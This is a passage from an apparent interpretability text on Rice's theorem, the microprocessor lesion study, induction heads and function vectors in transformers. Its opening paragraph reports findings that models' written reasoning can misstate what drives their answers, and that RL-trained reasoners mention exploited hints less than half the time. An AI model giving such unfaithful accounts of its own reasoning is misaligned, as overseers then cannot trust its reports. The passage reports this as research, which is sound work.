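When a model reasons step by step, the text it writes becomes part of the program for the next token. This text is usually in plain English but may be a poor guide to the computation. *TRACE* (2026) summarises findings that models' explanations can misreport what drives their answers, and that an answer can stay the same after researchers cut short or corrupt the reasoning that supposedly led to it. It also cites evidence that models trained to reason with reinforcement learning mention the hints they exploited less than half the time. The MicroPy network's written state doesn't have this problem, because the rules of the language fix what each line means and what must follow from it.

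### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers go further and argue that questions about what a network computes are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

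The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could detect the property "outputs 7 when given 5" in any program. It could then determine whether any program M ever stops, by checking a new program that runs M first and then outputs 7. The new program has the property exactly when M stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine whether M stops for every M.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They add that developers could still build models with proven properties from operations with proven properties, and they favour machines that are guaranteed to halt. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) similarly connects the theorem to neuroscience, under certain assumptions, and also describes systems that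 people can reverse-engineer. The theorem means that no single method works for every program, but it does not rule out proving something about a particular program.

It also depends on programs that might run forever. A single forward pass always ends, and anyone with the weights can run it and look at the result. Questions about all possible prompts are harder to answer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether there is any input that a given transformer accepts. This problem is undecidable in general, even though each pass ends, because inputs can be of any length. With a limit on length, which deployed language models have, it becomes decidable but is still computationally hard.

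Undecidability does apply to idealised transformers that can generate text without limit, such as the universal transformer Γ designed by Qiu and colleagues. Even if we know every weight in Γ, no algorithm can determine for every prompt whether Γ will finish its answer. Access to the activations wouldn't help either, so this limit isn't specific to studying weights.

For real models, the practical obstacle is predicting behaviour on untried inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and although a researcher can run any one of them, they can run only a tiny fraction in total.

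### A microprocessor running three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the methods of neuroscience would explain a machine that engineers already understand. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had described a similar scenario as a thought experiment. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 switching transistors in the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall starting up, with nobody playing.

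In the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time by holding it on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. The rest made no difference. They also tried six other kinds of analysis:

| Method | Finding | What engineers know about the chip |
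|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, including ones that store state | There is only one physical type |
| Tuning curves, which relate a transistor's switching rate to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning in a few transistors | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, but strong across the group | The underlying interactions are simple |
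| Average activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers influence the accumulator, with no influence back in Pitfall | The influence runs both ways |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

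Each of the 186 transistors belongs to some simple general-purpose circuit, such as an adder. If only one of the three games needs that circuit while starting up, only that game fails without it, but a fourth game might need it too. The finding therefore depends on which programs were tested as well as on the chip, and Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors". Likewise, other tasks might use the six heads in Gemma-2 that the shifted sums depend on.

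*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) draws a broader lesson from the study, arguing that activation patching and other methods of AI interpretability repeat the same mistake. This goes too far, partly because understanding the chip and understanding its games are separate problems. The processor reads the code for Donkey Kong from memory, so even a perfect analysis of the wiring could not have recovered the game, and not recovering it isn't a failure of method.

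By contrast, engineers were able to recover the chip's own logic. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the packaging in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the circuits, partly by hand. The resulting diagram is accurate enough to run the games. Engineers can also explain the chip in terms of registers and adders, because they know how people design processors. Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them. Researchers studying a trained network already have the equivalent of the wiring diagram in its weights, but they mostly don't know what kinds of components to look for.

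Jonas and Kording compared games that differ in almost everything, such as Donkey Kong and Pitfall. They thought that lesions would be far more informative if they could also control the exact code the processor was executing at the time. People who study language models do have this one advantage, because they can control the code by writing the prompts. Ye and colleagues, for example, compared shifted sums with ordinary ones, which differ in little besides the rule.

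## Induction heads

The induction head is a component that researchers know how to look for in a trained transformer. It is a very small learned interpreter. Its in-context program is a list of pairs, and its only operation is to look up what followed the current token earlier in the text.

### How two heads complete a pattern

Take the sequence D A B C A, which should continue with B. One ordinary attention layer isn't enough, because the vector at B holds only B and its position, and nothing in it matches the final A. The mechanism therefore needs two heads in different layers:

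1. At every position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer reads from the position before and writes that token into the residual stream. The vector at B now also holds "preceded by A", and the vector at C holds "preceded by B".
2. At the final A, the induction head in the later layer gives a high score to any position that holds "preceded by A". Here that is the position of B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B from there to the final position, which raises the logit for B.

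In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward parts, and found each step in the weights. Here e_X is the embedding of token X, pᵢ is the vector that marks position i, and u_X is the row of the output matrix that computes the logit of X. Superscripts number the layers.

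| Step | Product of weights | Where it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the previous position | pᵢᵀ W¹_QK pⱼ | j = i − 1 |
| Match the current token with "preceded by" | e_Xᵀ W²_QK W¹_OV e_Y | X = Y |
| Copy the token found there | u_Xᵀ W²_OV e_Y | X = Y |

W¹_OV appears in the middle row because the later head matches against what the earlier head wrote. The network had 32 tokens and 32 positions, so each product is a 32 × 32 table. Each table has a single prominent diagonal and a little noise. Muşat and colleagues call their full set of tables a complete description of the model's behaviour, since the tables are enough to work out its attention and output on any sequence.

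The rule can therefore be read from the weights, but none of the tables pairs A with B. One compares each token with itself, and another maps each token to itself. A network that had memorised the pair in training would need a large value somewhere for A with B. If the sequence changes to D A C B A, the same tables give C. Olsson and colleagues write in the 2022 work described below that induction heads largely "decouple" A from B and so hold no fixed table of which token follows which.

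In small attention-only models, researchers can search for this structure without running the network. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and Elhage and colleagues (2021) found them in both the matching and copying steps of induction heads in the small models they studied. More recent methods that automatically split weights into parts have also recovered induction heads. But the same behaviour can come from different weights. There is evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous A and fetches its position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one to land on B.

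### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They could not yet reverse-engineer these heads in models with feed-forward layers, so they defined them by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit.

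"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's average loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This score includes everything a model gains from a longer context, such as knowing the characters' names, so it covers much more than learning a task from examples.

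They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, while one-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. Consistent with this, on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

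This coincidence in timing was one of six lines of evidence. To test for causation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match against a blend of each token and its predecessor, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also ablated heads one at a time and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

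Further evidence came from a 40-layer model, in which some heads that copied random sequences also matched less literal patterns. One tracked a sentence across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues also argued that the mechanism of matching and copying should work as well on abstract features as on tokens. Their measurements looked much the same in small and large models, with no sign that a different mechanism took over in the large ones.

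Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence from ablations in small models, but they did no ablations in their full-scale models. There, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning depended mainly on the heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improved, which something else could explain. For example, a model might learn at that point to chain heads across layers in general, and induction heads might be only one of several mechanisms that result. The large models also had only about 15 snapshots over training, so a coincidence was less surprising. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for this claim as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large ones.

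### How training builds the mechanism

Muşat and colleagues explain how gradient descent can produce an induction head. In their task, the network receives N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. For the theory, they simplify the setup further. Each layer's output is concatenated with its input instead of added to it, all weights start at zero, and each training step uses the average gradient over all possible data. They also assume that rotating the vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged.

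If each vector has D numbers, this network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that, for any D, 19 numbers determine all of these weights throughout training. This is because rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged, so the average gradient cannot be biased toward any direction. Each block of weights must therefore remain a multiple of the identity matrix, a multiple of a fixed matrix that links the positions of items to those of their labels, or a sum of two such multiples.

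In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and they correspond to the three steps of the mechanism. When Muşat and colleagues trained only those three, the induction head still emerged, slightly sooner. They proved the 19-dimension result for the simplified network, but showed only by experiment that three dimensions are enough.

They also prove, under further assumptions, that the steps emerge in reverse order. At first the heads attend to everything about equally, but the network can still reduce its loss by outputting an average of the context, which includes the right label. This trains the copying step. Matching comes next, because even an untrained first layer mixes a little of each item into its label. Once both are in place, a strong gradient towards attending to the previous position makes the remaining step form quickly. The total time grows with the square of N, so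 longer contexts delay the induction head. The theory doesn't cover natural text or feed-forward layers, but it shows how gradual training could produce a sudden improvement.

### Finding a head and depending on it

Since 2022, researchers have gathered causal evidence about induction heads in larger models. Crosbie and Shutova removed a small fraction of induction heads and found that this reduced the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Sabry and Belz (2025) cite this result in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* and ask whether a model with strong induction heads necessarily depends on them.

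Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on natural text, and compared them with models that also saw spans of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. These repeated spans made up as much as half of the examples early in training and tapered off to none. All models of a given size received the same amount of training computation. Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads, about one per layer, and tested the models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, with ten examples each. The table gives the change in score relative to the intact model.

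| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copied spans: induction heads removed | With copied spans: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At the two smaller sizes, training with copied spans made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but removing the strongest ones hurt performance less than in models trained only on natural text. The contrast is weaker at 1 billion weights, because the model trained only on natural text had earlier and higher peaks of induction activity and also depended on it more. That model also did best on the 19 tasks. The measurements are noisy, since removing random heads improved one model's score by 17%.

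A small drop also doesn't prove that induction is unimportant to a model, because the experiment tests only dependence on particular heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copied spans may create several heads that can do the same job, in which case the others would take over when the strongest are removed.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues took the translation head as a sign that one mechanism could do both literal and abstract copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that larger models mostly use separate sets of heads for the two kinds of copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

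The division shows up in words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may receive as "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a string of random tokens precedes such a word and then appears again. They patched the output of one head at a time from each prompt into another that lacked the first occurrence. They applied the patch just before "w" and measured its effect on the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that copies only the next token should have little effect that far ahead, so a large effect suggests that the head carries the whole word. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

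The two sets of heads barely overlap, and they attend to different positions. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", while its concept heads attend to "ane", the last piece of the word. Some heads do a bit of both.

Ablation separated the functions of concept heads and token heads. Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Removing concept heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at exact copying. Removing token heads stopped it from copying nonsense and had little effect on the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads can do it. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b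 were less clear.

With 32 token heads removed, the models started to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Given a Python loop that collects every other item of a list, Llama-3-8b rewrote it as a list comprehension. This suggests that a prompt's code can reach later layers both as exact tokens and as something closer to its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues argue that concept heads may matter more than token heads for in-context learning in general. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, are another candidate. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) study models during training to examine whether induction circuits are the foundation of all in-context learning.

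### A hidden grid in the activations

There is also a more specific dispute about how much induction heads explain. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B the words visited by a random walk over the grid, so that each word is a neighbour of the one before, but the prompt never mentions a grid. The model should continue with a neighbour of the last word, and its accuracy is the total probability it gives to those neighbours.

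Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens. They plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. With enough context, the sixteen points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

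Another possible explanation is that the model was just repeating neighbours it had already seen. With n words, the chance that a given word has appeared in l random draws is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. For 25 words this reaches 98% after 100 tokens, but the model's accuracy didn't follow this curve, rising slowly and then faster. A curve requiring two appearances didn't fit either. However, both curves assume perfect recall after a fixed number of appearances, and the accuracy of a copying mechanism that grew stronger with each repetition would also rise more slowly.

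#### The explanation by induction circuits

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that the model solves the task by copying. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so an induction head that copies it will always give a valid answer. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved as induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero.

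| Heads removed | Accuracy after a long walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

For comparison, spreading the probability evenly over the sixteen words would score about 0.20. Removing the top 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy but left the grid visible in the activations, so the geometry alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing previous-token heads disrupted both the grid and the predictions. This result is harder to interpret because induction heads depend on previous-token heads for their input, so losing either the grid or that input could explain the errors.

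Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads, which mix a little of each word's predecessor into its vector. The predecessor is always a neighbour, so a word's average vector includes an average of its neighbours. To test this, Arditi gave sixteen words random vectors of 4,096 numbers and added to each the mean of its neighbours' vectors. One round produced a clear grid. In the model itself, the vector for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the two words' average vectors, as expected from this explanation.

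Mixing can therefore produce a grid, but Arditi acknowledges that it doesn't explain when the grid appears. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, while the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Accuracy also continued to rise with context after 32 induction heads were removed, which could be due to weaker induction heads or some other mechanism.

#### The argument that both mechanisms run

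In *Belief or Circuitry*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers structure. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid with stretches on a ring made of the same sixteen words. When the two were mixed equally, both shapes appeared in the activations, in separate directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. That is plausible, but they don't report applying Arditi's mixing procedure to the same walks, which would show whether that procedure produces a blend.

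Their causal evidence comes from 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair has one walk on the grid and one on the ring, both 1,400 tokens long and ending in the same word. They replaced the residual stream at the final position of the ring prompt with its value from the grid prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, it moved by 0.598 when they patched layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. They also added five times the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations on ring prompts. This moved the preference by 0.449, while random vectors of the same length moved it by 0.019.

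The patching result is weaker evidence of inferred structure than it may seem. By layer 30 the network has nearly finished computing its answer, so the patch transfers most of that answer, however the network produced it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by looking at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. At layer 30 the patch favoured these neighbours too. But the patch comes from the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 tokens crosses each of the grid's 24 edges about 58 times on average. Induction heads could have retrieved the neighbours there, and the patch could have transferred the result to the ring prompt.

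Their other findings are also open to question. The model needed more context to follow the grid than the ring, which they attribute to a preference for simpler structures. A copying head that strengthens with repetition would produce the same pattern, because each pair of words recurs more often on the ring. They also report that the normalised Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, although a lower value should indicate a better match to the graph.

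#### What would separate the accounts

One approach is to set a task that copying can't solve. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The prompt gave a random walk on a grid of words, then examples of a rule such as "go two steps down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Two words that far apart never appear next to each other in the walk, so recalling adjacent pairs doesn't help.

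The models did poorly, even though their activations represented the grid. Their best scores were about 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid, and even this may overstate how much they used the grid. The six examples and the query use 13 of the 16 words, and no word repeats, so guessing among the remaining three would score 33%. Some models scored over 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle.

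Lepori and colleagues also found that models predicted valid neighbours reliably when the answer came straight after the walk, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the answer in the model's reply. The grid in the activations was equally clear in both cases. The induction account predicts this failure. In the second case, the last token before the answer is part of the formatting, so an induction head that matches the current token can't match the last word of the walk. Together, these results suggest that a grid in the activations often goes unused, at least in these models.

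They don't settle whether Llama-3.1-8B makes some use of the grid in the original task. Park and colleagues report that changing activations along the grid's main directions affects the model's accuracy, but this could also disturb the information that induction heads match on. Omitting one edge of the grid from the walk would be a more direct test. The other 23 edges are enough to work out where the missing one belongs. When the walk reaches one end of the missing edge, a model that had inferred the grid should give the word at the other end more probability than other words it hasn't seen next to the current one. A model that only recalled exact pairs should not.

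Even a positive result would need a further check, because neighbouring words have similar vectors and an induction head that works with inexact matches might also favour the missing neighbour. Repeating the test with the induction heads removed would help to distinguish the two explanations. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' next steps include ablating individual heads at the layers where patching had its effect.

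## How examples in a prompt become a task representation

Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a large language model will usually answer "light". An induction head can't produce this answer by copying, because "light" isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, then apply it to a new word. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single activation vector can represent the inferred task. When they inserted such a vector into the model's activations as it processed a prompt without examples, the model often did the task.

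### Extracting the vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a crude version. They ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on many antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average at the same place while GPT-J processed a new word with no examples. It gave the right antonym 24% of the time. To get a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task:

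1. Run the model on many prompts that contain examples of a task, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers within the prompts, so that "hot" might go with "down" and the examples no longer show the task.
3. On a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads out of 448.
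5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the chosen heads. The sum is the function vector for that task.

Adding function vectors to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the queries the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "daily" means', GPT-J normally continued with "every day", but with the French vector it continued with "tous les jours".

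Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler procedure that needs only one prompt and no selection of heads. They gave the model some examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and stored the whole residual stream vector at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on the real query without examples and replaced the vector at its arrow with the stored one. The stored vector can't contain the answer to the real query because it was computed from a different one. Across 18 tasks, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples, while models with neither examples nor a vector reached only 10–20%.

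Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the examples conflict. They gave LLMs examples of picking the last item in a list, but inserted the task vector for picking the first item. The LLMs picked the first item 78% of the time, even though their later layers could still attend to the examples.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads and the heads that supply function vectors have each been proposed as the main explanation of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two in twelve models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

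They gave each head two scores. For the induction score, they used a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that an induction head would copy. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' test with shuffled answers. They treated the top 2% of heads on the induction score as induction heads and the top 2% on the function-vector score as function-vector heads.

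The function-vector heads and induction heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the function-vector and induction scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. An experiment that removes the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry information about the task.

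For the ablations, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1–20% of a model's heads with averages. They then tested accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each, none of which they had used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads in all but the smallest model, where the effects were similar, and the gap widened with model size. Removing induction heads was still worse than removing random ones. But when the researchers spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still cut accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that in earlier ablations, researchers including Crosbie and Shutova credited induction heads with the effects of heads that do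 both jobs.

The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads because of how the researchers chose each kind of head. They chose induction heads by where the heads attend on random text. They chose function-vector heads by how much the heads affect answers to prompts with examples, which is close to what the ablations measure. Testing on new tasks only partly removes this advantage. The results are good evidence that larger models can learn from examples without their purest induction heads, but weaker evidence that the function-vector heads all work in the same way.

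Yin and Steinhardt's results also don't contradict the main measurements by Olsson and colleagues, which compared how well a model predicts tokens late in a text with how well it predicts early ones. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the improvement between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Induction heads may matter more for predicting long texts, and function-vector heads for learning a task from examples.

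The two kinds of head are also related during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each Pythia model and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

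Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Function-vector heads may instead perform both roles throughout training, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt doubt this, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. A more direct test of the stepping-stone idea would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. Accuracy on tasks with examples starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads do, so something other than function-vector heads must cause the early gains.

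### How several examples become one task

A function vector appears at the last token of the prompt, but the examples it summarises are spread over earlier positions. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information from the examples reaches the last token in Gemma-2 2B. Their circuits consist of connections between positions in the prompt. They cut a connection by replacing the information one position received from another with values from a prompt made of random words, in every layer and head at once.

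Researchers first tested the simplest possible route, in which the model processes each example separately. In a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, and then asks about Peru, the position of "Paris" takes information from "France" and the position of "Tokyo" takes information from "Japan". The last position then takes information from "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Peru". This route was nearly enough for some tasks, but failed badly on capital cities and on capitalising words. For those, the model also needed connections between examples, such as from "France" to "Japan" and from "Paris" to "Tokyo".

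The table gives accuracy with ten examples. The last column gives the accuracy of the circuit that Bakalova and colleagues chose for each task. The circuit for copying has no connections between examples.

| Task | Full model | Examples processed separately | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
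| Capitalise a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

The chosen circuits recover at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task. Most connections between examples are in the lower half of the network, and most connections to the last position are in the middle and upper layers. So the model first adds information from earlier examples to its representation of each example, then combines the examples at the last position. The function-vector heads mostly belong to this second stage.

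To find out what the connections carry, Bakalova and colleagues replaced parts of the information passing through them. The last position worked just as well when it received other valid pairs of countries and capitals, so it doesn't depend on the particular words. It failed when it received mismatched pairs, such as France with London. But when the task was to name a person's sport, mismatched pairs preserved over 90% of the accuracy, apparently because the model only needs to detect that the examples go from people to sports. The connections between examples mainly carry the type of input or output, such as that the answers are cities.

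These connections matter more when examples are ambiguous. "Put" is the same in the present and past tense, so the example "put → put" fits both copying and changing tense. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model still got 95% right, but processing the examples separately gave only 56%. A circuit with many more connections reached 90%. Accuracy then dropped to 46% when the researchers replaced the last position's information about the three unambiguous verbs with values computed in a prompt that had no ambiguous verbs. Doing the same for the seven ambiguous verbs had no such effect. It seems that the unambiguous examples pick up information from the ambiguous ones around them, and that this helps determine the task.

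In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the combining step in more detail, mostly in the same model. They obtained a vector for each example by letting the last position read only that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). Inserting the sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the function vector's effect.

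The weight of each example depends on attention. In ordinary prompts, function-vector heads mostly attend more to recent examples. In ambiguous prompts, they attend more to the examples that identify the task, and information from earlier examples strengthens this effect. Passing information between examples helps most consistently by changing the QK circuit's output, which determines where the heads attend, rather than the OV circuit's output, which determines what they write.

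Bakalova and colleagues studied one family of models on five simple tasks and didn't interpret individual heads or feed-forward layers. Their circuits show which positions exchange information, but not how the model recognises that "France" and "Paris" are a country and its capital.

### Three circuits in a small model

Researchers can watch the ability to infer a task develop by training a small network from scratch. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two attention layers and a small feed-forward classifier on three tasks, each of which assigned labels at random to the same 64 kinds of item. Each prompt contained four items with their labels under one task, then a different item for the network to label. The network couldn't copy the answer from the examples, so it had to memorise the three sets of labels and work out which set applied.

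Its accuracy rose in three jumps, each with a new circuit:

1. The network ignored the examples and relied on what it had memorised about the final item. It got 30–40% right, about what it would get by guessing among three tasks.
2. It also attended to the labels in the prompt, but not to which item each one belonged to. Accuracy rose to about 75%.
3. The first layer combined each item with its label, and the second layer read from these combined pairs. Accuracy reached 100%.

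The labels in a prompt can help a network even if it ignores which items they belong to. Suppose two tasks each match eight items to eight labels, one to one, and the prompt shows four labeled items before the final one. The final item should get label A under one task and B under the other. If B appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be A. The wrong candidate is among the four labels with probability 4/7, and otherwise the network has to guess, so its expected accuracy is 4/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 79%. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks restricted to this circuit, with 8, 16 and 32 items, and their accuracy closely matched the theory.

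The label-only circuit may also explain why language models can do well even when the labels in their examples are random. In the small network, accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels rose as this circuit formed. Gemma-2 seems to do something similar on the person-to-sport task, where it uses the types of the words and largely ignores how they are paired.

The evidence that large models contain the same circuits is limited. In GPT2-XL, Minegishi and colleagues found that labels attend to their own examples mainly in earlier layers, while the query attends to labels mainly in later ones. The small network's final circuit has the same order, but in GPT2-XL they measured only attention, not its effects. With two heads per layer, even the small network improved more smoothly, because different heads developed different circuits in parallel.

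In this network, the prompt can only select among programs already in the weights. The labels are random, so four examples of a new, fourth task would give no information about the label of a fifth item. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports related evidence from small transformers trained on sequences generated by random transition rules. In one of them, the task vectors seemed to encode how likely each stored set of rules was given the prompt, rather than the transition probabilities themselves.

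### Selecting a program and running it

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference, which lets a program call a procedure without containing the procedure's code. On this view, the learned interpreter has one stage that reads the examples and produces a compact signal, and another that does the task in response. Inserting the vector by hand shows that the signal can cause the model to do a particular task, but not how the later layers turn "dark" into "light". Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the transformer forms or uses the vector.

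Two of Todd and colleagues' findings suggest that much of the computation a function vector triggers happens in later layers. The vectors had little effect when added in late layers, where few computations remain. The vectors also encode more than a list of likely answers. When the researchers converted them directly into token probabilities, the vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but the one for antonyms gave words such as "lesser" and "negate". When they used substitute vectors that matched only the top 100 tokens, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48% to 5%.

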